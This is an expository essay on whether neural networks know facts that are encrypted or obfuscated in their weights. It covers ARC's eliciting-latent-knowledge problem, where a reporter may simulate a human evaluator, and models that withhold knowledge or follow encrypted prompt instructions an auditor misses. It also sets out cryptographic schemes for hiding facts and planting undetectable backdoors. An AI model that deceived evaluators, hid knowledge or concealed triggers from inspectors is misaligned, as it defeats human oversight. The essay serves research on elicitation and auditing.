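# Encrypted and obfuscated facts in neural networks: does a network know what cannot feasibly be read out of it?

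## What it means for a network to know a fact, and why cost enters the definition

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes facts into the weights by hand. When the trained network receives an input, it computes successive layers of intermediate numbers, its activations, and the last layer produces the output. The output often shows only a small part of what the network has computed. Latent knowledge is information about the world that a network represents but does not include in its output.

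A network's weights or activations determine an encrypted or obfuscated fact, in that only one answer is compatible with them, but no feasible procedure can recover it without some extra advantage, such as a secret key. Whether the network knows the fact depends on what "know" means for a collection of numbers, and much of the debate about that in AI safety research goes back to a story about a diamond.

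### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from theft. The owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so they train an AI system to do it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

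Christiano and colleagues hold that in such a case the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because it predicted the footage correctly. A tampered camera no longer shows the room, so a forecast based only on events in the room would be wrong. To predict the altered image correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account.

That "must" has an exception. A giant table pairing every action sequence with a picture would also predict the doctored image, without representing tampering. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses the same exception for machines that imitate human conversation. A finite table could do this, but its size would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and it would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson reports other people's argument about minds, that explaining how a compact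 program could do the same requires supposing that it contains representations of concepts. He takes no position on whether this settles anything about sentience. The case of the predictor needs only the claim about representations, and that claim relies on a network of realistic size being too small to hold the table.

Getting the knowledge out is a separate problem. The obvious method is to attach a second output, a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter is trained on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter do perfectly on these cases. A direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's own model of the situation, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage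 fools people, which is when the owners need the truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that correct training data do not rule out a simulator. If a training strategy selects indifferently among agents that perform optimally in training, and the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside training, the result may be an agent that simulates the evaluator, even though all the feedback was correct.

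This problem can arise even when nothing has been deliberately hidden. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The fact about the diamond may be in the activations in a form the AI can use, while humans don't know how to translate it into their own terms.

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knows". Their problem statement requires that the trained model never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They list signs that would together be strong evidence of knowing. The question concerns something real with observable effects, and the model understands how people talk about it. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the real state of affairs, and that tracking is part of why the model scores well in training. These signs are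 not necessary conditions, and the final decision rests on human judgement.

Their appendices also limit what counts as success. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to the human. If tiny machines in Bob's neurons make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because Alice has no concept of the actual cause. The elicitation method may also use only about as much computation as the original system needed, since a method that used much more would give people a reason to build the system without it.

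### Why it is not enough that the weights determine the fact

A definition of what a network knows should include who is asking and what resources they have. Without these, a network would know whatever its weights and activations contain, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) shows how easily such loose definitions cover too much. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, it separates a strong sense of knowing a rule, which requires explicit representation, from a weak sense, which requires only conformity. A neural network consults no stored list of rules, so on this account it has no knowledge in the strong sense. Conformity is too weak a standard, because networks with very different inner workings can conform to the same rules.

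Information content is also too weak a test of whether a network knows a fact. The number 8051 is 83 times 97, and because a whole number breaks into primes in only one way, anything that stores 8051 also determines 83 and 97. In the same way, a network that stores the product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, even though no known method for ordinary computers can factor the product in a realistic time. If information content were the only test, the network would know both primes, and so would a sheet of paper with the product written on it.

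Formal definitions can have the same problem. Friedl and colleagues call a variable knowable to an agent if every observation the agent could make leaves one value of the variable with probability 1. Under that definition, the two primes are knowable to anyone who has seen their product. They mention in a footnote that one agent might infer more than another because it has more computing power, but they set this possibility aside by assuming that all agents make optimal use of their models. That simplification is reasonable for studying honesty, but it removes the limits on computation that make an encrypted fact different from a plain one.

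Researchers who train small classifiers, or probes, on a network's activations ran into the same problem. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the representations that the language model BERT computes from a sentence provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the sentence itself. The general reason is the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can never add information to it. In the SmartVault, the predictor's activations are a function of the camera feed and the planned actions, so for a given predictor the feed and the plan already carry at least as much information about tampering as the activations do. Yet nobody would say that the camera feed knows about the tampering. The predictor turns the information into a form that something downstream can use. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the same point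 about probing and concludes that its purpose was never to estimate mutual information (the standard measure of shared information). Usable information, a later refinement of that measure, quantifies the difference between information that is present and information that can be used.

Logicians faced this problem long before language models existed. In the standard formal models of knowledge, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a defect called logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella examine four remedies in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. One is algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows what its own algorithm can work out. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) makes the related point that a program and its input already determine the output, but running the program still gives explicit knowledge of that output, and doing so takes computational steps and memory.

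Aaronson gives the example of the largest known prime, which in 2011 was 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2<sup>43112609</sup> − 1" picks out exactly one number, and one can write a program guaranteed to find it, yet nobody would accept the phrase as a new record. He explains that a fast method turns the formula for the record prime into its digits, in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, while nobody has a similarly fast method that provably finds the next prime. If he is right, mathematicians have long called a prime "known" only when they have a fast way to compute its digits.

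### A definition with a budget in it

The general form of a cost-based definition is that a network N knows a fact f, relative to an elicitor with budget c, access A and prior information I, if that elicitor obtains f from N within c and could not do so without N. The elicitor is whatever tries to get the fact out, such as a person, a probe or a whole training procedure.

The definition makes sense only if "obtains" means obtaining the fact reliably over a range of cases, with a success rate clearly better than guessing. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether the diamond is in the vault will be right half the time, and for any single fixed fact there is a trivial program that prints it.

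A decoder is a procedure that takes the network's weights, activations or outputs and returns the fact. The budget c must cover both finding the decoder once and running it each time someone uses it. It can count computing steps, queries to the network, training examples or money. Finding and running a decoder can require very different amounts of resources. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program to pass the Turing test might exist although finding it would take exponential resources.

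Real studies set budgets of this kind. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as having latent knowledge of a biomedical term's identifier code if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers is correct. With 500 samples, more terms would probably pass. The test also depends on prior information, the I of the definition. The researchers had the correct codes and could mark the answers. Someone without them might see 50 different codes and not know which to believe, so relative to that person the model would know much less.

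Access A ranges from black-box access, which allows only queries, to white-box access, which gives the full description of the network including its weights, with intermediate levels between them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model built to withhold what it can work out about vulnerabilities in code. The model resisted the elicitation methods tried on it, but its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, contained evidence of the withheld solution. An elicitor who sees the trace is therefore much better placed than one who sees only the answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) includes an easier case, in which a model trained to give hints about a secret word reveals the word through its hints, so queries alone can be enough. In a harder case from the same paper, a model has learned to decode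 and follow an encrypted instruction in its prompt, and an auditor who has not learned the code may take the instruction for something harmless.

The last clause, "could not do so without N", keeps the elicitor from smuggling the fact in. Someone who teaches a network chemistry and then quizzes it has not discovered that it knew chemistry. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the difference between eliciting and teaching when the elicitor fine-tunes the network, that is, trains it a little further on new examples. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

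EDL = Σ ℓ(θ<sub>i−1</sub>; x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>) − n · L<sub>test</sub>(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i under the weights θ<sub>i−1</sub> that the model had before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L<sub>test</sub>(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new data. Suppose a model's loss is 5 bits on its first example and 1 bit on every later one, with a final test loss of 1 bit. The model has then absorbed 4 bits. If those 4 bits unlock a broad skill, the model very likely had the skill already, whereas a skill that takes millions of bits was learned in training. The number of bits depends on the training algorithm, so even this measure is relative to the elicitor's method. A small number of bits can also supply the crucial information, since a typical secret key is only 128 or 256 bits long.

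Oddly, the clause implies that a network can stop knowing a fact when the elicitor has more computing power. Suppose N stores two large primes openly. An elicitor who has only their product and a laptop can get the primes only from N, so N knows them. An elicitor with a machine powerful enough to factor the product does not need N, so relative to that elicitor N does not know them.

### Some cryptographic vocabulary

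Cryptographers use polynomial time as a stand-in for what a bounded opponent can feasibly do. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 100, a procedure whose number of steps is the cube of the length needs a million steps, and one that doubles its work with every added symbol needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. The fit with feasibility is imperfect, but Aaronson defends the line between polynomial and exponential as a middle ground. The difference between n steps and 2n depends too much on the machine, and the difference between finite and infinite ignores distinctions that people care about, such as finding a solution versus checking one.

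A probability is negligible if, as keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length. To give a sense of scale, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try is about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A feasible attacker can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, the total chance is also negligible.

Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, and a short secret string called a key turns it back. In some schemes the same key encrypts and decrypts. In public-key schemes anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Given only the output for a randomly chosen input, no polynomial-time procedure can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying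 two large primes is the standard candidate. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one for a new message.

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test, given a sample from one of them, can tell which it came from with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Good encryption makes ciphertexts of "the diamond is here" and "the diamond is gone" indistinguishable to anyone without the key. With unlimited time one could usually try every key and see which one yields a sensible message, so the ciphertext still determines the answer. Such a fact is computationally hidden. All of this rests on unproved assumptions, including that one-way functions exist. Proving that they exist would also prove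 P ≠ NP, and Aaronson describes a proof of P ≠ NP as blocked by huge known obstacles.

### The problem that hidden facts pose

Christiano and colleagues mention encryption once, in a footnote about people. They imagine one person operating the vault while an equally intelligent person watches. The operator could write some text and encrypt it, and the observer would need exponential time to recover it. The observer's intelligence doesn't help, because only the operator has the original text.

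Suppose someone encrypts a note that gives the diamond's location, stores the ciphertext in a network's weights, and gives the key to an engineer who has never seen the note. The engineer can read off the location in a fraction of a second and could not have learned it without the network. An inspector with the same weights and the same computer, but no key, does no better than guessing. By the cost-based definition, the network knows the diamond's location relative to the engineer but not relative to the inspector, although the weights are identical. The signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list suggest that the network does not know the location in either case, since the note does not affect its performance. But if the network also contained the key, decrypted the note and acted on it, those signs would suggest that it does, even if the inspector still could not read the note.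 This leaves open whether the engineer's key is part of what the network knows or only part of what the engineer knows.

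## Encrypted facts: how the place of the key decides who can read them

Suppose the fact is the four-digit code of a safe, 2750. The owner writes it into a note of a few sentences and encrypts the note with a standard cipher and a 128-bit key. The engineer and the inspector from the previous section both want the code. The inspector knows which cipher the owner used but, as before, starts without the key. (Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows the method and only the key is secret, which they call Kerckhoffs's principle.) What the two can find out depends on where the owner put the key.

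### The ciphertext is in the weights and the key is nowhere in the system

In the simplest arrangement, the network has memorised the ciphertext, a string of a few hundred characters, and the engineer keeps the key on a slip of paper. If someone asks for the code, the network can print the string or reply that it has no answer. It can't recover the note, because the key is in neither its weights nor its input.

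As with the encrypted note about the diamond, the engineer can decrypt the string at once, while the inspector has to search for the key. For a good cipher, no known method is much faster than trying keys one by one.

The code is hidden only computationally, so the string still determines it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence and its French translation. Encrypting the English sentence leaves its information about the translation unchanged, but a model that could translate the original can't translate the encrypted version.

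### The ciphertext and the key are both in the weights

Now the owner also puts the key and a decryption routine into the weights. When asked for the code, the network decrypts the note and outputs 2750. Anyone who can query the network can get the code with one query, so the encryption doesn't protect it.

Access matters more if the developer has trained the network to refuse the question. A user with black-box access then has to find a wording that gets past the refusal, while an inspector with white-box access has other options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is about hidden triggers in language models, but one of its premises also applies here. A self-contained model computes its answer only from its weights and its input, so any key it uses must be in one of the two.

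The inspector can therefore look for the key in the weights. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has about 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> places where a 128-bit key could start, and a processor core that tests a billion keys a second would try them all in about two minutes. This search fails if the key is spread over many weights. But if the network still decrypts the note before refusing, the plain code must appear somewhere in its activations, and the inspector can run the network on the question and look for it there. That might take weeks of skilled work, but far less work than trying every possible key. Obfuscating the network could prevent this. It is a separate question whether ordinary training can put a key into the weights in hidden form at all.

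### The key arrives with the input

The engineer can also keep the key and type it in with the question. The network then applies its decryption routine to the stored ciphertext and prints 2750. With a wrong key it prints gibberish. An inspector with only the weights is no better off than when the key was nowhere in the system, because the decryption routine in them is public anyway.

That can change with the engineer's first query, which puts the key in the prompt and perhaps in a log file on the server. The defender in Kaneko's analysis has access to every input and system prompt, and so can read the key. An inspector who gets the log no longer needs to search for the key, and can decrypt the note from then on without the engineer. Security therefore depends as much on how the operator handles logs as on the cipher.

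The owner can instead put the key in the weights and the ciphertext in the input, as in the model described earlier that had learned to follow encrypted instructions in its prompt. The fact then comes from outside, and the network only decrypts it. Someone who intercepts the prompt alone sees a meaningless string, but someone who also has the model may be able to read the fact just by querying the network.

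### The weights fix the key, but deriving it is expensive

People often encrypt in two stages. A fast cipher with a random 128-bit key protects the note, and a public-key scheme protects that short key. Suppose the weights hold the encrypted note, the encrypted 128-bit key and the owner's public key for RSA, the best-known public-key scheme. An RSA public key consists of a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. To encrypt a number m, one computes

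c = m<sup>e</sup> mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder on division by N. To decrypt, one computes c<sup>d</sup> mod N, where d is the number for which e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who knows p and q finds d almost instantly. Without them, nobody knows a practical general way to get d other than factoring N.

In a small example with the number 8051 from the previous section, the factors are 83 and 97, so (p − 1)(q − 1) is 7872, and with e = 5 the private exponent d is 3149. The code 2750 encrypts to 1691, and 1691<sup>3149</sup> mod 8051 gives 2750 again. If a network's weights hold 8051, 5 and 1691, they therefore determine the code completely, although neither the code nor the private exponent is stored in them.

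Even if N is enormous, the inspector can break this toy version by encrypting all ten thousand possible codes with the public key and seeing which one gives the stored ciphertext. Something similar happened in November 2026, when the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson published a hash of the title of an unreleased paper. A hash is a short fingerprint that a one-way function computes from a text. According to a Scott Aaronson post quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Michael DeBono recovered the title by using the AI models Gemini and Fable to guess plausible titles. He could not have computed it from the hash alone, and relied on prior knowledge of what such a title might look like. Encrypting a random 128-bit key instead of the code prevents this kind of guessing, because there are far too many keys to try.

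The inspector has two ways in, searching for the 128-bit key or factoring N.

There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A core testing a billion keys a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports an attack on a different problem that took about 2<sup>65</sup> operations and roughly 1,380 core-years. At that rate, 2<sup>128</sup> operations would take about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> core-years, a similar figure. A billion cores would need several hundred times the age of the universe. A quantum computer could search with Grover's algorithm in about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, but the steps must run one after another, and at a million a second they would take about half a million years.

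Factoring takes less computation, and the amount needed keeps falling. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit RSA number and an encrypted message as a challenge. According to *Integer factorization records*, about 600 people contributed over the internet to factoring the number, from September 1993 to April 1994. The message printed seventeen years earlier could then be decrypted, and it read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

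In 2020 the factoring record was RSA-250, which has 250 digits (829 bits) and took roughly 2,700 core-years to factor, according to *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020). The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in about 4,900 GPU-days. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000 and reports that Lu used the established algorithm, the general number field sieve, but made its most expensive step about ten times cheaper by moving it to GPUs. Sixteen days after Lu found the factors, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the help of Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) reports that this took about 30 GPU-years of computing over ten days, on up to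 2,048 GPUs. An anonymous monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), still listed RSA-896 as the public record on 1 December 2026.

RSA keys in ordinary use have 2,048 bits. The running time of the number field sieve grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>),

and by this formula a 2,048-bit number is about 3.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> times harder than RSA-896, which is also the site's figure. That makes about 10<sup>12</sup> GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Extrapolating this far is crude, since the formula leaves out memory and lower-order terms, but the inspector would still do far better to attack N than to search for the 128-bit key.

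These figures apply to an inspector who has only the weights and ordinary computers. If the inspector finds the owner's private key in a stolen backup, decryption takes a fraction of a second instead of 10<sup>12</sup> GPU-years.

Even temporary use of a key, without a copy of it, can make later decryption much easier. The attack reported by Xakep requires being able to submit numbers for a while to a device that performs the raw RSA private-key operation. During that time, an attacker can decrypt any ciphertext they have by submitting it. The answers they collect also reduce the computation needed to decrypt ciphertexts they obtain after losing access. For a 2,048-bit key, the work falls from 2<sup>112</sup> operations to 2<sup>90</sup>, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The researchers carried out the attack on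 a 1,024-bit key, but their paper had not yet passed peer review. The attack doesn't work on most common uses of RSA, because they add padding to the numbers first.

A better factoring algorithm would help every inspector at once, but a better theorem about factoring may not help any of them. In November 2026 Google published a proof by its AI system Cogentic which, if correct, gives the first rigorous guarantee that factoring takes no longer than a formula of the same shape as the one above. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) calls it a possible improvement on a bound from 1992. However, the constant is 105 instead of 1.92, as 杨 (2026) points out in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*. For a 2,048-bit N the guarantee comes to about 10<sup>1921</sup> steps, far more than trying every number up to N. An elicitor has a fixed amount of computation, so a result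 about how the number of steps grows is of little use for judging whether it can break a particular key.

Someone might also have a better algorithm and keep it secret. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), the paper behind them did not concern RSA. If the rumours had been true, an inspector at that company could have read the safe's code, and nobody outside the company could have discovered this by examining the weights.

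A quantum computer would reduce the work of breaking RSA the most, because it could factor large numbers efficiently, as Peter Shor showed in 1994. An older design by Gidney and Ekerå needed 20 million physical qubits, the computer's noisy hardware units, to break RSA-2048. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced this to under one million, running for less than a week. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimated 100,000, though *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that this design needs much more demanding connections between qubits and would run for nearly a month.

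In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave an estimate of about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are a superconducting design that strongly suppresses bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, and the estimate assumes that bit-flips never occur. A November paper, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), used language models to search for circuits with fewer Toffolis, which are resource-intensive logic gates. The Gidney and Ekerå design needed 2.7 billion. All of these are calculations about machines that don't exist. According to the monitoring site, the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21.

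### The network computes on the ciphertext and never decrypts it

Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the decryption key compute on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. Plain RSA allows this for multiplication. In the toy example, anyone can double the code 2750 without seeing it. They encrypt the number 2 with the public key, which gives 32, and multiply it by the stored ciphertext 1691. The result mod 8051 is 5806, which decrypts to 5500.

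Multiplication alone can't answer a question such as "is the code above 5000?". A computer can answer any question of this kind with two operations on bits, XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ, and AND, which gives 1 if both are 1. One simple scheme supports both. The secret key is a large odd number p, and a bit m encrypts to

c = m + 2r + pq,

where r is a small random number and q a large one. To decrypt, the key holder takes the remainder of c on division by p, which is m + 2r, and checks whether it is odd or even.

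With p = 101, the bit 1 encrypts to 712 when r = 2 and q = 7, and to 508 when r = 1 and q = 5. The sum of the two ciphertexts is 1220, which leaves remainder 8 when divided by 101. The remainder is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, which is 1 XOR 1. The product is 361,696, which leaves remainder 15. This remainder is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 AND 1. Adding and multiplying ciphertexts therefore carries out XOR and AND on the hidden bits.

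The remainders grow with every operation, and once one passes 101 the result may decrypt wrongly. In 2009 Craig Gentry solved this problem by running the decryption procedure itself under encryption, with an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh ciphertext of the same bit with a small remainder, so the computation can continue as long as necessary.

Suppose the weights hold the safe's code as 14 encrypted bits, along with a circuit that compares two numbers. A large enough neural network can imitate any circuit of logic gates, so a developer could in principle build this one in. Given the input 5000, the network compares it with the encrypted code and outputs one encrypted bit, which the engineer decrypts as 0, meaning "not above 5000". A different code might have given 1, so the output depends on the code. The engineer can find the code with fourteen such questions, even with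 only black-box access. The inspector can record every activation, but every part that depends on the code is encrypted, and a probe trained on the activations without the key would do no better than guessing.

The network can't make visible use of the code either. If it printed "yes" in plain text noticeably more often when the code was above 5000, anyone could use the network to tell encryptions of high codes from encryptions of low ones, which secure encryption rules out. The network would need the key, or help from someone who has it, to open the safe or let the code visibly affect its behavior in any other way.

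Most practical homomorphic schemes rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. They hide data by adding noise to a grid point, which makes the original point hard to find. For speed, designers often choose lattices with extra algebraic structure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. Aaronson explains, in the post that Tsai quotes, that for a lattice of fixed rank the running time grows only as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, where n measures the structure, which is much slower than exponential growth. But the running time is also exponential in a power of the rank, and the danger to encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part.

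For now the attack is theoretical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who reviewed the work, the attack would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Block also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, urging researchers to find other foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data. If someone broke the scheme in the safe example, the inspector could read the code directly from the stored bits.

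### The one-time pad

An unlimited observer could read the code in all five arrangements. The one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a random string as long as the message and used only once, defeats even that observer. Suppose the owner encrypts just the four digits and draws the pad 8163. Adding the pad to 2750 digit by digit and dropping the tens gives 0813. The owner stores 0813 in the weights and destroys the pad.

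Trying every pad doesn't help someone who finds 0813. The pad 8163 gives the code 2750, the pad 9689 gives 1234, and exactly one pad fits each of the ten thousand possible codes. All pads were equally likely, so each code remains exactly as likely as it was before anyone looked at the weights. The weights contain no information about the code, so no amount of computation can recover it from them, whereas enough computation would eventually recover a computationally hidden code.

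The length of the message compared with the key also matters, which is why the owner put the code in a note of several sentences. Suppose the note were only 128 bits long, containing only a fixed phrase and the four digits. There are 2<sup>128</sup> keys, and a wrong key has a 10,000 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of turning the ciphertext into a well-formed note, so about ten thousand wrong keys would do so. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could only guess the code. With a 256-bit note, the expected number of such keys falls to about 3 × 10<sup>−35</sup>, so the ciphertext almost certainly determines the code.

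If the engineer copied the pad before the owner burned it, the engineer can subtract 8163 from 0813 digit by digit and get 2750, which would not be possible without the network. So the network knows the code relative to the engineer by the cost-based definition, although its weights on their own give no more information about the code than four random digits would. By the same reasoning, the engineer's copy of the pad knows the code relative to the inspector, who has the weights.

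## Undetectable backdoors: a trigger that only the key holder can produce

Besides facts about the world, such as the safe's code, a trainer can hide a fact about the network itself by planting a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the output on special inputs called triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant one.

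In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The network's inputs are the customer's name, age, income and address, and the loan amount. The bank tests the network on applications that Snoogle has never seen and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built the network so that a slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which digits to change. The bank's test misses this because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits by chance.

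### How the definition works

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure, which takes data and returns a classifier h whose output is +1 or −1, here "approve" or "reject". Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h<sub>b</sub> together with a secret key. Activate takes any input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h<sub>b</sub>(x′) = −h<sub>b</sub>(x),

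where γ is a limit on how much the input may change. Since Activate reverses the output in either direction, Snoogle could also use it to get an approved application rejected.

The backdoor is undetectable if the networks that Train and Backdoor produce are computationally indistinguishable. The backdoored network must therefore be about as accurate as one trained honestly, and triggers must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs. Otherwise, a simple accuracy test could distinguish them.

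The strength of the guarantee depends on the tester's access. A backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable if testers with that kind of access can't tell the networks apart. The bank's accuracy check is weaker than either test because it measures only an average over typical applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a separate property, non-replicability, which concerns people who have already seen triggers. Snoogle's customers see their applications before and after cleaning. The backdoor is non-replicable if even a large collection of such pairs, for applications the customer chose, doesn't help the customer produce a new one. The definition compares an attacker who has the pairs with one who has only the network, and requires them to succeed almost equally often. It can't require that nobody ever finds a small change that flips the output, because many honest classifiers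 have such weak spots by accident, called adversarial examples.

### The signature version

Suppose Snoogle built a 128-bit password into the network and made it approve any application that contains the password. A random input would almost never match, so queries would not reveal the password. But anyone who reads the weights could find the password and use it, just as the inspector could find a decryption key in the weights.

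A digital signature avoids this, because checking a signature and producing one take different keys. In the signature version of the backdoor, the network contains the public verification key, and Snoogle keeps the secret signing key. An input is a trigger if one part of it is a valid signature on the rest.

The small RSA numbers from the previous section also work for signatures. The network holds 8051 and the exponent 5, while Snoogle keeps the private exponent 3149. To sign the message 1691, Snoogle computes 1691<sup>3149</sup> mod 8051, which is 2750. To check the signature, the network computes 2750<sup>5</sup> mod 8051, gets 1691 and accepts. The check never uses 3149. (Real schemes hash the message first. Otherwise anyone could pick a number and raise it to the fifth power mod 8051, and the number they picked would be a valid signature on the result.) With numbers of realistic size,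 someone who reads the network can check any signature but can't feasibly make one.

If one-way functions exist, this method can backdoor any classifier, and the backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. The backdoor is non-replicable because a secure signature scheme stays unforgeable even to someone who has seen many signatures on messages of their choice.

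The signature check is visible in the weights, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. An auditor who finds one inside a loan classifier has good reason to be suspicious and can remove it. Training the network a little further is less likely to help, because the check gives the same negative answer on every input the bank has. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, therefore typically gets no signal to change it.

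### The random-features version

Many training procedures begin by drawing random numbers. In a method called random Fourier features, the network has one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden-layer weights from a normal distribution and keeps them fixed while training the output layer on the data. In the random-features version of the backdoor, Snoogle follows this procedure on the bank's data, except that it draws the hidden-layer weights from a different distribution.

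Samples from this distribution look like ordinary normal noise, except that they cluster at regular intervals along one secret direction. Cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers. The key is a vector in the secret direction. Each hidden unit computes a cosine, and adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign. The output layer sums these cosines, so its output also changes sign and the decision flips.

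The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor is by reduction. Suppose the bank's auditor had a fast test for it. Someone with numbers of unknown origin could then run the honest training procedure on them and apply the auditor's test to the resulting network to learn whether the numbers were normal or pancakes. But telling these apart is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe even a quantum computer can't do in polynomial time. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 is for structured lattices, so it doesn't directly threaten this assumption.

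The guarantee holds even if Snoogle hands over the training data and the random numbers along with the weights, and even if it gives the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. To prevent such a backdoor, the bank would have to provide the random numbers itself, or generate them jointly with Snoogle so that neither side controls them. That works if the bank is only renting computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on Snoogle to choose the training method.

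Snoogle gives up non-replicability to get this secrecy. The altered application is the original plus the key, so a customer who has both can recover the key by subtraction and use it on any other application. The key also gives less power than it seems to, because according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without it can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the planted ones. Only the fact that Snoogle tampered with the random numbers stays secret.

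Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They doubted that a straightforward use of obfuscation would achieve both.

### Four facts about one backdoor

"Does the network know its backdoor?" can mean at least four things: whether it knows that a backdoor exists, that a given input is a trigger, what some trigger is, or what the secret key is. Kaneko similarly treats detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger, reconstructing the rule for triggers and removing the behaviour as separate problems for a defender.

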